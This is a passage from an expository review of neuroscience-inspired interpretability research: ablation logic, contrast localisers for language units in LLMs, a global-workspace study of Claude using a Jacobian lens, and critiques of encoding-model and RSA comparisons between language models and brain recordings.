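An intervention can show that a part matters without showing what it does. Suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but after permanent damage to the same region, the bird sings badly for a while and then recovers. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disrupts the circuits downstream. The immediate disruption therefore doesn't show that the silenced region produces the song.

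An ablation in a network is more like sudden silencing than permanent damage, because the other parts keep the weights they learned when the ablated part was working. Suppose a part outputs 5 on every prompt, and a later neuron fires only when its input is above 4. Setting the part's output to zero silences the neuron and may ruin the answer, even though the part carries no information about the prompt. Replacing the output with its average, 5, changes nothing. To imitate permanent damage, a researcher could ablate the part and briefly retrain the rest of the network. If the behaviour returned, the part would not be indispensable, though the network might have learned a new way to produce it.

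We can know what each part does without knowing how the parts depend on one another. In the mouse experiment on planning movements, researchers had to work out how the two halves of a motor region keep a plan active during a delay. The table shows the results expected under several possible arrangements.

| Arrangement | After silencing one half | After silencing both halves |
|---|---|---|
| Each half maintains the plan by itself | The silenced half stays disrupted | Neither half recovers |
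| Each half needs the other | Both halves are disrupted | Neither half recovers |
| Either half can maintain the plan and restore the other | The silenced half recovers | Neither half recovers |
| Another region restores the plan | The silenced half recovers | Both halves recover |

In the experiment, the silenced half recovered in time only when the other half was intact. This result fits only the arrangement in which either half can restore the other. Neither experiment alone would have been enough.

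Finally, Hu and colleagues recommend testing which parts of an explanation stay the same across training runs, tasks and models, and then reconsidering the original choice of what to study. For example, if an algorithm stays the same while different attention heads carry it out, the algorithm may be the better level of explanation. Hu and colleagues also point out that research on vision networks has repeated much of the history of neuroscience, moving from single selective neurons to groups of neurons and then to interventions. Researchers who know that history could avoid some of its mistakes.

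### Looking for a language network

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed a complete experimental procedure from neuroscience. Neuroscientists identify a person's language regions with a localiser, a short test that compares brain activity when the person reads sentences with activity when they read lists of non-words. Regions that respond more strongly to the sentences count as the language network, wherever they lie in that person's brain.

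AlKhamissi and colleagues gave language models 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. They treated each entry of the residual stream after each layer as a unit, so a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 entries has 131,072 units. For each unit, they calculated

t = (m_s − m_n) / √(v_s/240 + v_n/240)

where m is the average activation, v is its variance, and s and n stand for sentences and non-words. If a unit averages 2 on sentences and 1.5 on non-words, with a variance of 1 on both, t is about 5.5. They selected the units with the highest values of t, usually the top 1%.

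They then ablated these units in ten models and compared the damage with that from ablating the same number of random units. They measured damage with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Ablating the top 0.125%, or about 164 units in a model of the size above, gave an effect of 0.8 on three sets of language tests, while ablating random units gave 0.1. When they ablated the top 1% in one model, it continued "The quick brown fox" almost entirely with repetitions of "fool". When they ablated random units instead, it correctly wrote "jumps over the lazy dog".

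The selected units also responded to new material much as human language regions do. They were most active for sentences, less active for real words in scrambled order or grammatical sentences made of invented words, and least active for invented words in scrambled order. They responded less to equations and computer code than to ordinary language. Small sets of them predicted brain recordings better than randomly chosen units did.

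These results show that the units matter for processing text, but it is less clear whether they form a language network in the neuroscientific sense. People with damage to language regions can often still do arithmetic and reason about other people. AlKhamissi and colleagues found no such separation in the models, because a model that can't process text can't do any task it receives as text.

Random units are also a weak control. The procedure favours units with large differences in activation between sentences and non-words. These units may have unusually large activations in general, and zeroing them could damage almost any behaviour. A stricter control would use units that have equally large activations but don't distinguish sentences from non-words. The localiser would also select a top 1% of units in a model without any specialised units, so selection alone isn't evidence of specialisation.

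The same approach worked less well for other abilities. To find units for demanding reasoning, AlKhamissi and colleagues compared hard and easy arithmetic. To find units for reasoning about other people's beliefs, they compared ten stories about a person's false belief to ten about an outdated photograph or map. They tested ten models of up to 13 billion parameters in each case. Ablating the units for demanding reasoning caused the expected damage in three models, and ablating the units for reasoning about beliefs did so in four.

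In a broader study involving two of the same researchers, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models and five models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They compared the selected units with random units and with the least active ones. Ablating the least active units sometimes did more damage than ablating the highly active ones. Ablating units selected by the mathematical localiser often harmed social reasoning more than ablating those selected by the social localiser.

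These findings don't show a double dissociation, a standard neuroscientific test of whether two regions have different functions. In a double dissociation, damage to one region impairs the first ability but spares the second, and damage to the other region does the reverse. Jamaa and colleagues conclude that this kind of localiser may not find units with a specific causal role. The original comparison with random units couldn't have revealed the problem, because units that matter for everything would also pass it.

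Work on narrower grammatical categories has given more encouraging results. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) identified key neurons for different parts of speech in Llama 3 and measured how often ablating them changed a word's part-of-speech tag.

| Part of speech | Key neurons ablated | Random neurons ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 59.2% | 4.1% |
| Verb | 46.3% | 4.5% |
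| Adverb | 37% | 0.85% |
| Noun | 22.3% | 4.9% |

The large gaps show that the key neurons matter more than random ones, but a double dissociation would also require the verb neurons to have little effect on nouns. There may also be limits to how finely grammar divides. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that language models use the same units for several kinds of agreement. This suggests that "agreement" is a better category for describing the models than each separate rule.

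### A global workspace in Claude

A localiser requires researchers to choose an ability in advance, while a theory can predict how a whole system should be organised. Global workspace theory, which originated with the psychologist Bernard Baars, describes the brain as many specialised processors that work in parallel, mostly outside awareness. A small part of their information enters a shared workspace, where every processor can use it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a deliberate plan about where to go shopping, which a person can describe, control and reason with. Meanwhile, circuits adjust the person's posture without any such description, control or reasoning. Philosophers call the availability of information for these uses "access consciousness", and distinguish it from whether having the information feels like anything.

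Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a similar division in Anthropic's Claude models. The theory implies that information in the workspace should be available for verbal report, so they started by looking for activations that make the model likely to produce particular words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a small change at layer ℓ affects the final layer:

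J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Here h is the residual stream. The average covers 1,000 prompts and includes effects on the current token and all later ones. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and then converting the result to word scores as the model does after its last layer gives a ranked list of words. Averaging over many prompts is essential because an activation for "spider" might make "eight" more likely in one prompt and "web" more likely in another. Over many prompts these effects largely average out, leaving the word "spider" itself.

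Each word in the vocabulary therefore has its own direction at each layer. The "J-space" consists of the activations that are sums of only a few of these directions, usually at most 25. It never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations.

To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers swapped the strengths of two of them and left the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, if the direction for "spider" has a strength of 3 and the direction for "ant" has a strength of 0.5, the swap makes them 0.5 and 3. After this swap, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "6" instead of "8". Researchers used the same reasoning when they replaced Texas with California in the Dallas circuit, but the J-lens doesn't require training a transcoder first. Across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate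 step, swaps produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The direction for "spider" might partly encode the answer "8", in which case swapping it would bypass the second step. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swaps of the intermediate concept had to happen earlier than swaps of the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer.

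Another experiment tested whether any representation of a concept would work as well as one in the J-space. The researchers found a direction for each intermediate concept without the J-lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the concept. They then split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and swapped each part separately on 90 prompts.

| What the researchers swapped | Share of the direction's variance | Trials with the predicted answer |
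|---|---|---|
| The part inside the J-space | about 10–15% | 61% |
| The remainder | about 85–90% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held at its original values | about 85–90% | 6% |

Most of the information about the concept lies outside the J-space, but most of the concept's effect on the answer passes through the J-space. Even the information outside the J-space affects the answer mostly because later layers write the concept back into the J-space.

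### Which predictions held

Global workspace theory also predicts that routine tasks do not need the workspace. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". The model then answered "French" when asked which language a passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens in all these tasks, so its list of words alone would not have shown which tasks depended on it.

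A test of line length gave a similar result. The model can break lines at roughly the right width without any numbers appearing in the J-lens. When the model was asked how many characters a line had, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed its answer. The same swap did not affect where the model broke its lines. Suppressing the most active J-space directions at every position also left most basic abilities intact but impaired more complex reasoning.

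The table compares these and other results with what the theory expects of a workspace.

| Expected property | Result in the Claude models |
|---|---|
| The system can report the contents | Supported, partly because of how the J-lens selects directions |
| The system can bring a concept in on request | Supported, though telling the model to ignore a concept also brought it in to some extent |
| Many processes can use the same contents | Partly supported: the same kind of swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength |
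| Routine tasks don't depend on it | Supported on the tasks tested |
| It holds only a few things | Partly supported: about 25 active words, but perhaps only six separate ideas |
| Contents enter all at once or not at all | Preliminary support |
| Feedback loops keep contents active | Absent within a forward pass |

The result for verbal report is the least surprising, since the J-lens selects directions by their effect on words. The result for routine tasks is more informative, but its value depends on how the researchers define "routine". Gurnee and colleagues suggest that independence from the J-space could serve as a definition of automatic processing in a language model. Under that definition, the prediction could never fail. It can be tested only on tasks that people would call automatic before seeing the result, such as continuing a passage in the same language.

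The swaps on number words also often failed. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or the J-lens may have found the wrong directions for them. The lens covers only single-token concepts, so it probably misses part of any workspace that exists.

### What neuroscientists and philosophers objected

Anthropic invited outside experts to respond in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Two of them, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, helped develop the neuroscientific version of global workspace theory. They called the finding a landmark but listed several differences from the brain. In their theory, the workspace has dedicated neurons with long connections, while the J-space shares its neurons with everything else the model represents. Activity in the brain's workspace also sustains itself through feedback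 loops, whereas information passes through a transformer's layers once for each token. They note that successive layers and the model's own output might partly serve the function of those loops.

Dehaene and Naccache were also not convinced that the J-space shows "ignition". In a brain, a stimulus just strong enough to reach awareness sets off a sudden, widespread burst of activity, while a slightly weaker one fades. They proposed giving a model stimuli of gradually increasing strength to see whether J-space activity rises smoothly or jumps. After reading their draft, the Anthropic team added an analysis of ambiguous inputs. The early layers represented the ambiguity, but the J-space quickly settled on one interpretation. Dehaene and Naccache regard this as progress but still want more evidence.

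The theory also led to new experiments. The researchers adapted a test that psychologists use on people. They gave Claude a passage that implied France without naming it, then asked it in some trials to name the country and in others to name a different one. Ablating the direction for "France" in the early part of the J-space barely affected Claude's ability to name France when asked to, but made it about five times as likely to name France when asked for a different country. This is a good reason to take the theory seriously, because a general loss of ability would have affected both tasks.

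Another proposed test is less decisive so far. The model had to learn that a sequence starting with "violin" always ends with "river", with a varying number of words in between. Early results suggest that ablating the J-space harms performance only when there is a gap. The theory predicts this because it holds that bridging a delay requires conscious access. But longer gaps may just make the task harder, and so easier to disrupt.

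The philosophers Patrick Butlin and Robert Long, with Derek Shiller and Dillon Plunkett, called the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that interpretability research had yet found. They remain uncertain about parts of the case for a workspace, and very uncertain about whether the models have any experience, which they treat as a separate question from access. Dehaene and Naccache disagree. They expect the puzzle of experience to dissolve once scientists can explain in enough detail how conscious information is processed. The swap experiments can't settle this dispute because both sides accept their results.

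Anthropic was studying its own models, and Dehaene and Naccache were assessing support for their own theory, so independent checks are important. Neel Nanda's commentary replicates some of the findings on an open model. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model, and concludes that the work does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

### Borrowing from an unfinished science

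Neuroscientists have no agreed explanation of the brain to apply to artificial networks. Jonas and Kording point out that specialists disagree even about how to divide the brain into regions and generally don't know how a region's outputs depend on its inputs. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that global workspace theory has competitors. A researcher who assumes this theory is right may look for a workspace in a network, find something that roughly fits, and overlook a better description.

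Researchers can use neuroscience's rules of evidence without accepting any theory of the brain. A double dissociation requires only two parts, two abilities and a way to damage each part. The failure of the social and mathematical localisers would be just as informative if nobody had ever found the corresponding regions in people. Holding the J-space fixed cuts the success of a swap from 28% to 6%. Even if global workspace theory were rejected, this finding would still show that a small part of the activations carries most of the effect on the answer.

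Researchers can also apply these rules more strictly to networks than to brains, because they control every activation in a network. Dehaene and Naccache describe swapping one conscious thought for another as an experiment that neuroscientists would like to do but cannot.

Researchers need hypotheses as well as rules of evidence, and Jonas and Kording list better theories among the things that could have helped them understand the chip. A theory of the brain can be a useful source of hypotheses about an artificial network even if it is wrong about brains, provided that it makes specific predictions that researchers test on the network. Hu and colleagues apply the same standard in the other direction, treating a mechanism found in a network as only a hypothesis about the brain until there is independent evidence from brains.

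## Comparing models with brain recordings

Independent evidence from brains usually comes from recordings of people's brain activity while they read or hear the same text as the network. Researchers most often use an encoding model to test how well the network's activations predict these recordings.

### From a sentence to a predicted response

Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, built an encoding model in these steps:

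1. Five people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in an fMRI scanner, which measures changes in blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity. The researchers averaged the response across the language regions of the left hemisphere and across the five people, which gave one number y per sentence.
2. GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, processed the same sentences. The researchers saved its activation vector x, which has 1,600 entries, at the last token in layer 22.
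3. They fitted a regression that predicts y from x.
4. They used it to predict the responses to sentences they had held out, and correlated the predictions with the measured responses. The correlation was 0.38.

The regression finds the weights w and offset b that minimise

Σ (y_i − b − w·x_i)² + λ‖w‖²

The first term is the prediction error. The second keeps the weights small. Without it, a regression with 1,600 weights and at most 1,000 sentences could fit the training sentences perfectly but predict new ones badly.

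A correlation of 0.38 is hard to interpret alone, because no model can predict the noise in the recordings. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, estimate the noise ceiling by predicting one person's recordings from everyone else's and extrapolating to an infinitely large group. They then report

normalised score = correlation / noise ceiling

A model's normalised score is its correlation with the brain recordings divided by the ceiling, so a correlation of 0.3 under a ceiling of 0.5 gives 0.6. Tuckute and colleagues' model had a normalised score of 0.68, with a ceiling of 0.56. It explained about 46% of the variance it could have explained, not 68%, because variance goes with the square of the correlation (0.68² ≈ 0.46). The ceiling is also an estimate, and the score changes with it. If the ceiling in the first example were 0.4, the score would be 0.75.

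### Comparing distances instead

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) requires no regression. A researcher measures how far apart every pair of stimuli is in the network's activations, does the same for the brain recordings, and correlates the two lists of distances:

RSA score = corr(d_network(i, j), d_brain(i, j)) over all pairs i, j

Suppose, with invented figures, that two sentences are about dogs and a third is about share prices. In the network, the distance between the dog sentences is 0.2, and their distances to the third are 0.9 and 0.8. In the brain, the corresponding distances are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. The score is high, at 0.89, because both systems place the dog sentences closest together.

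RSA and regression can disagree about the same network. Suppose one entry of the activation vector represents the topic, 99 others vary just as much for unrelated reasons, and a brain region responds only to the topic. Regression can give the topic entry a large weight and predict the region well. RSA counts all 100 entries equally, so its score will be low. Regression therefore tests whether the information is available in the network, while RSA tests whether it dominates the network's activations.

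AlKhamissi and colleagues tested several measures by giving the network random tokens while keeping the recordings of people reading real text. A useful measure should give a much lower score in this case. The score from centered kernel alignment, another measure based on similarities between pairs of stimuli, hardly changed, and it was higher for untrained networks than for trained ones. Regression separated real text from random tokens more clearly than RSA did. This is a good reason to prefer regression on these datasets, but a measure can pass this test and still rank two trained models wrongly.

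### The case for correspondence

The first strong results came from vision. In 2014, Daniel Yamins and co-authors found that the better a network was at recognising objects, the better it predicted the activity of neurons in a high-level visual area of monkeys, although nobody had trained it on brain data. Later studies found similar matches for hearing and language. In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and co-authors compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings. GPT2-XL did best, and on one dataset it accounted for 100% of the variance that could be explained given the noise in the recordings. The researchers took this as evidence that the brain's language system may also be optimised to predict the next word.

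*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) argues more modestly that networks must contain enough information to predict how the brain's language regions respond to varied sentences, so the two correspond at least partly. The correspondence isn't one-to-one, since language models also learn things like where to put line breaks. As a control, *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) repeats the analysis with three similar transformers trained on other kinds of data, to check that the match depends on exposure to human language and not only on the architecture.

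Training generally improves a model's match with brain recordings, but only early on. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested eight Pythia models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at 34 stages of training. The models' scores peaked after roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens and then levelled off or declined, though training continued to about 300 billion. The scores tracked formal competence (knowledge of grammar and other linguistic rules) more closely than functional competence (such as world knowledge and reasoning). This fits evidence that people with damaged language regions can often still reason.

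As a language model trains, it becomes better at predicting activity in the brain's left hemisphere than in the right. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) finds that this difference also emerges along with formal competence. This result is harder to dismiss than a single high score, because language depends mainly on the left hemisphere in most people.

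Training data also affects how closely a model matches brain recordings. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, compared Llama 2, trained mostly on English, with Baichuan2, a model of matching design trained mostly on Chinese. Baichuan2 matched recordings from Chinese speakers best and those from English speakers worst, the reverse of the usual order. A low score for a language may therefore reflect the training data more than how its speakers' brains work.

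Evidence conflicts on whether larger language models predict brain recordings better. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* reports that they do, across models from 82 million to 70 billion parameters. But larger models also have longer activation vectors, which give the regression more predictors. When AlKhamissi and colleagues selected 128 units from every model, size no longer reliably predicted the score. The first study also reduced the vectors to a common length, by a different method, and larger models still predicted better. The two studies used different recordings and ranges of model size, so they don't settle whether scale itself helps.

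A language model's size may affect how well the order of its processing matches the brain's, as well as its overall score. In *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, Raugel, Rapin and colleagues (2025) compared 17 language models with the brain activity of people listening to 10 hours of an audiobook. Early layers best matched early brain responses, and deeper layers best matched later ones. This ordering depended on the model's size and on how much preceding text it received. Matching the order is a stricter test than matching an average, but in almost any system, simple properties such as the sound of a word become available before complex ones.

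Models that predict words better do not necessarily match brain recordings more closely. *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (2022) found that prediction error was a poor guide to brain scores across types of model, and that an older recurrent network outperformed GPT-2 in most of the language regions. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that word prediction and brain scores became less related once models predicted words better than people do. If the brain and the models optimised next-word prediction in the same way, one would expect a more consistent relationship.

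### How much simple properties explain

In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the three datasets used in the study that reported the 100% result. They concentrated on the dataset that produced it, in which people read short passages in a scanner. Earlier studies had chosen the held-out sentences at random, so other sentences from the same passage remained in the training data. An fMRI signal changes slowly, so neighbouring recordings resemble each other regardless of the text. A regression can therefore predict the response to a held-out sentence by identifying its passage and using the responses to neighbouring sentences.

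To measure this leakage, Feghhi and colleagues built features that contained no information about language. They gave each passage its own pattern, and neighbouring sentences within a passage got similar versions of that pattern. These features predicted the brain recordings better than GPT2-XL did, and they accounted for 82% of what GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 63% in another. GPT2-XL's early and late layers did best under random splits, but holding out whole passages nearly reversed the ranking and put the middle layers first.

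They then asked how much of the remaining score simpler features could explain. If R² is the share of variance a regression explains on held-out data, the overlap is

overlap = 1 − (R²_both − R²_simple) / R²_network

Suppose the simple features explain 3.0% of the variance, the network explains 3.5%, and both together explain 3.7%. The network adds 0.7 points to the simple features, which is a fifth of the 3.5% it explains alone. The overlap is the remaining 80%. The table gives the overlap measured with GPT2-XL as Feghhi and colleagues added features.

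| Features | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 39% | 61% |
| Plus a fixed vector for each word | 81% | 90% |
| Plus the sense of each word in context | 86% | 93% |
| Plus sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

For an untrained GPT2-XL, sentence length and position alone gave overlaps of 98% and 100%. An untrained network has position signals built in, and summing its activations over the words of a sentence also reveals the sentence's length. The success of untrained networks is therefore weak evidence that the transformer architecture resembles the brain.

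The other two datasets gave no better support. In recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain, the position of a word in its sentence accounted for 82% of what the trained GPT2-XL explained. In the third dataset, where people listened to stories, GPT2-XL predicted no better than chance once whole stories were held out. The leakage also affects other well-known results. *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* (Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2024) reported a good match after training on about as much text as a child might encounter, but Feghhi and colleagues list it among the studies that used random splits.

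The match is still informative, because fixed word vectors represent meaning, and a region that they predict probably responds to some aspect of meaning. But these vectors are the same in every sentence, whereas a transformer also combines the words. The high scores therefore gave little evidence about whether the brain combines words in a similar way.

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) applies much stricter tests, using three more recent sets of recordings. A network had to predict the brain recordings better than controls such as random features, or its own features shifted in time out of line with the words. It also had to match the pattern of similarities between brains, lose accuracy selectively when Jia removed a proposed mechanism, and come close enough to the level of agreement between brain recordings. The networks beat a baseline of simple properties in 196 of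 414 comparisons, but never beat both that baseline and the best control.

Jia checked that the tests could give a positive result, and an artificial signal planted in the data passed all of them. Real brain recordings gave mixed results. In one dataset, recordings from one session passed the similarity test when used in place of the network, but in another, one person's recordings failed it when compared with another person's. A language model's failure on that second dataset is weak evidence of a mismatch, because only 35 of the 414 comparisons had a positive correlation to begin with, and the features or recordings may have been too weak to reveal a match. Jia limits the conclusion to the data analysed.

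### Stimuli altered to separate the two

A network and a brain may agree on ordinary stimuli even if they rely on different properties, because those properties usually occur together. In photographs, for instance, a cat's outline nearly always comes with fur. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and co-authors showed people and image classifiers pictures with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People mostly saw a cat, while the networks often answered "elephant".

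In 2023, Jenelle Feather and co-authors generated images and sounds that produced almost the same activations in a late layer of a network as a natural image or sound did. If people processed them as the network does, the generated and natural versions should seem alike. Many of the generated versions were unrecognisable to people, and how recognisable they were had little relation to the network's score on standard brain comparisons. A high score on ordinary stimuli therefore doesn't show that a network is insensitive to the same differences as people are.

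In a language study, Carina Kauf and co-authors altered the sentences they gave to the network but kept the brain recordings of people reading the originals. Word meaning affected the score much more than word order did. The study also used random splits, but its result agrees with what Feghhi and colleagues found after removing the leakage.

### The defenders' replies

Defenders have accepted the complaint about leakage and changed their methods. AlKhamissi and colleagues held out whole topics so that the regression couldn't use neighbouring sentences, which halved the raw scores of trained models on the passage dataset. They found that untrained models still reached about half the score of trained ones, and they attribute this to the way a transformer combines words across a context. Their best untrained network used attention together with position signals, so the result is also compatible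 with Feghhi and colleagues' explanation.

Tuckute and colleagues give a stronger reply, because every sentence they used had six words and stood by itself. Neither a sentence's length in words nor its position in a passage could therefore explain the predictions. The encoding model also worked on three new participants whose data had not been used to train it. Its predictions correlated at 0.30 with their average response to the 1,000 ordinary sentences.

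Feghhi and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't study datasets with many hours of recordings per person, where complex features might explain much more than simple ones. Small datasets favour simple features because a regression needs many examples to estimate hundreds of weights. The criticism is strongest against the early claim that a language model had explained everything explainable. It is weaker against the claim that trained networks carry some information about brain responses that word lists and sentence positions don't.

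### Why a match is correlational

Each sentence is a common cause of activity in the network and the brain. If rare words produce large activations in the network and strong responses in the brain, the activations will predict the responses even if the network and the brain process the words differently. The regression weights also may not show what the brain uses, because a suppressor variable can have a large weight even if the brain does not use it.

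Experiments that change a language model provide evidence only about the model. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes training a model to remove the information that predicts brain recordings while preserving its ability to model text. This model did worse on linguistic tests than a control model that kept the information, and training a model to predict the brain better often improved its results. So information that predicts the brain is also useful to the model. Word meaning, for example, would both predict brain recordings and help the model even if the brain and the model processed it in completely different ways.

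### Choosing sentences to change brain activity

Researchers can also use the encoding model to choose new stimuli. In 2019, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used a vision network to design images that pushed activity at chosen sites in monkeys' visual cortex above its natural range. Tuckute and colleagues took a similar approach with language, using their encoding model to rank about 1.8 million sentences. They selected the 250 with the highest predicted responses, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will", and the 250 with the lowest, such as "We were sitting on the couch". New participants then read the selected sentences in the scanner.

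| Experiment | Participants | Sentences chosen to raise activity | Sentences chosen to lower activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds of sentence mixed together | 3 | +85.7% | −97.5% |
| Each kind in separate blocks | 4 | +12.9% | −56.6% |
| Sentences rewritten using the model's gradients | 2 | +57% | No reduction |

The percentages are relative to the response to ordinary sentences, which is small, so they can look large and vary a lot between designs. The first experiment raised activity by 0.27 standard deviations of the responses in a session and lowered it by 0.29. These effects are modest for any one sentence but very clear across 250 sentences. The rewritten sentences probably failed to lower activity because many of them resembled lists of words, which the encoding model had never seen in training.

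This is a real intervention, and it rules out leakage between neighbouring recordings as an explanation. It shows that these sentences change activity in the language regions and that the encoding model can find them, but not that the brain computes what GPT2-XL computes. In their own analysis, Tuckute and colleagues found that the response depends largely on how well-formed a sentence is and how surprising its words are, measured as −log p for each word given those before it. Picking moderately odd sentences might therefore work almost as well as using the encoding model. A better test of the network's internal representations would use sentences for which the encoding model and a rule based on surprise predict opposite effects.

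Later work has made the hypotheses easier to read. In 2024, Richard Antonello, Chandan Singh and co-authors used a language model to turn encoding models of small brain areas into short descriptions of what each area responds to. They then had a language model write stories to match the descriptions, and scanned people as they read the stories. The scans test each description, which a person can understand and dispute more easily than a list of 1,600 weights. The descriptions still only cover what activates an area, and the same activation could serve several computations.

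### The XAI2Brain proposal

*XAI2Brain* proposes explainability as a layer that connects networks, brains and human users. It distinguishes correspondence of representations, of mechanisms and of interactions with people. The hope is that findings in AI and neuroscience will inform each other. The paper repeatedly states that artificial and biological representations are not equivalent and that it considers only "functional and informational correspondences". It describes itself as a research roadmap and contains no new data or experiments.

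The disclaimer is sensible, given how little a high brain score establishes. But it leaves the main question unanswered, because almost any two systems that process the same text will share some information. To be useful, a claim of functional correspondence has to specify the function, the level of detail, and what result would disprove it. *XAI2Brain* doesn't do this for any of its levels.

The proposal also uses "alignment" both for similarity between a network and a brain and for explanations that suit the way people think. An explanation that is easy to follow may describe neither the network nor the brain. More natural explanations may well help users, and researchers can test that by measuring whether users make better decisions, but such a test would provide no evidence about the brain. The proposal is best read as a list of topics that belong together, and its call for "neuroscientific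 validation" still needs an experimental design.

### Grounding one explanation

The Dallas prompt can serve as an example of such a design, which first requires a mechanism in the model. Swapping Texas for California in Claude 3.5 Haiku has already revealed one, in which the state is a step towards the answer.

The comparison also needs a prediction about the brain that would be unlikely to hold if the brain lacked the mechanism. A high overall score on sentences about cities is not enough, because many accounts predict it. If people take the same two steps as the model, first Texas, then Austin, activity related to Texas should appear before activity related to Austin, and the Texas activity should be stronger when the question requires identifying the state.

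The third is a rival account, that reading "Dallas" may bring Texas to mind while the reader recalls Austin directly. To test this, an experimenter could compare the capital question with one about the city's football team, and then disrupt the Texas activity. The table sets out this hypothetical experiment.

| Account | Question about the capital | Question about the football team | Disrupting the Texas activity |
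|---|---|---|---|
| Texas is a step towards the answer | Texas before Austin | Weaker Texas activity | Slower or fewer correct answers about the capital |
| Texas is a by-product | Texas at any time | Equally strong Texas activity | No effect on answers about the capital |

Comparing the questions isn't decisive, because the word "state" in the first question might strengthen the by-product too, so the design also requires an intervention. Hu and colleagues recommend testing such predictions independently of the interpretability analysis and, where possible, of the model itself, using behavioural experiments, new recordings or interventions. They are cautious because a model can fit its training data with different computations from those that produced the data. Ablating language units or swapping concepts in Claude's workspace tests a prediction independently of the interpretability analysis,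 but not of the model.

### What recordings and wiring maps can supply

Current recordings can meet much of the second and third requirements. fMRI covers the whole brain, but in the datasets that Feghhi and colleagues analysed it took one measurement every two seconds or one per sentence, which is too slow to separate Texas from Austin. Electrodes on the brain's surface and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head, can follow activity over milliseconds. The electrodes cover only the areas where doctors have placed them to treat a patient, while MEG covers the whole head but blurs locations.

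The three main datasets in Jia's analysis have only 10, 9 and 11 participants. Recording many hours from each person helps estimate that person's responses, but so few people are a narrow basis for a claim about human brains in general.

The intervention is the hardest part. Researchers can choose what people read, and can disturb a brain region with magnetic pulses or, during some operations, with electric current. These methods affect many neurons at once, so they can't replace Texas with California without changing anything else. Showing someone the word "California" just before the question might make "Sacramento" a more common mistake, but it could do so by bringing Sacramento to mind directly.

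A wiring map shows which cells could influence which others. It can rule out a mechanism that needs a connection the brain doesn't have. But it doesn't record what the cells do, so it can't explain behaviour by itself, as He and colleagues noted of *C. elegans*. Researchers have since mapped the roughly 140,000 neurons in an adult fruit fly's brain, and about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex where they had also recorded the activity of many cells. With the mouse data, they can test whether neurons that respond alike tend to be connected, a question that also arises for features in a vision network. They can't test the Texas step with either map, because that requires a brain that can answer questions about state capitals.
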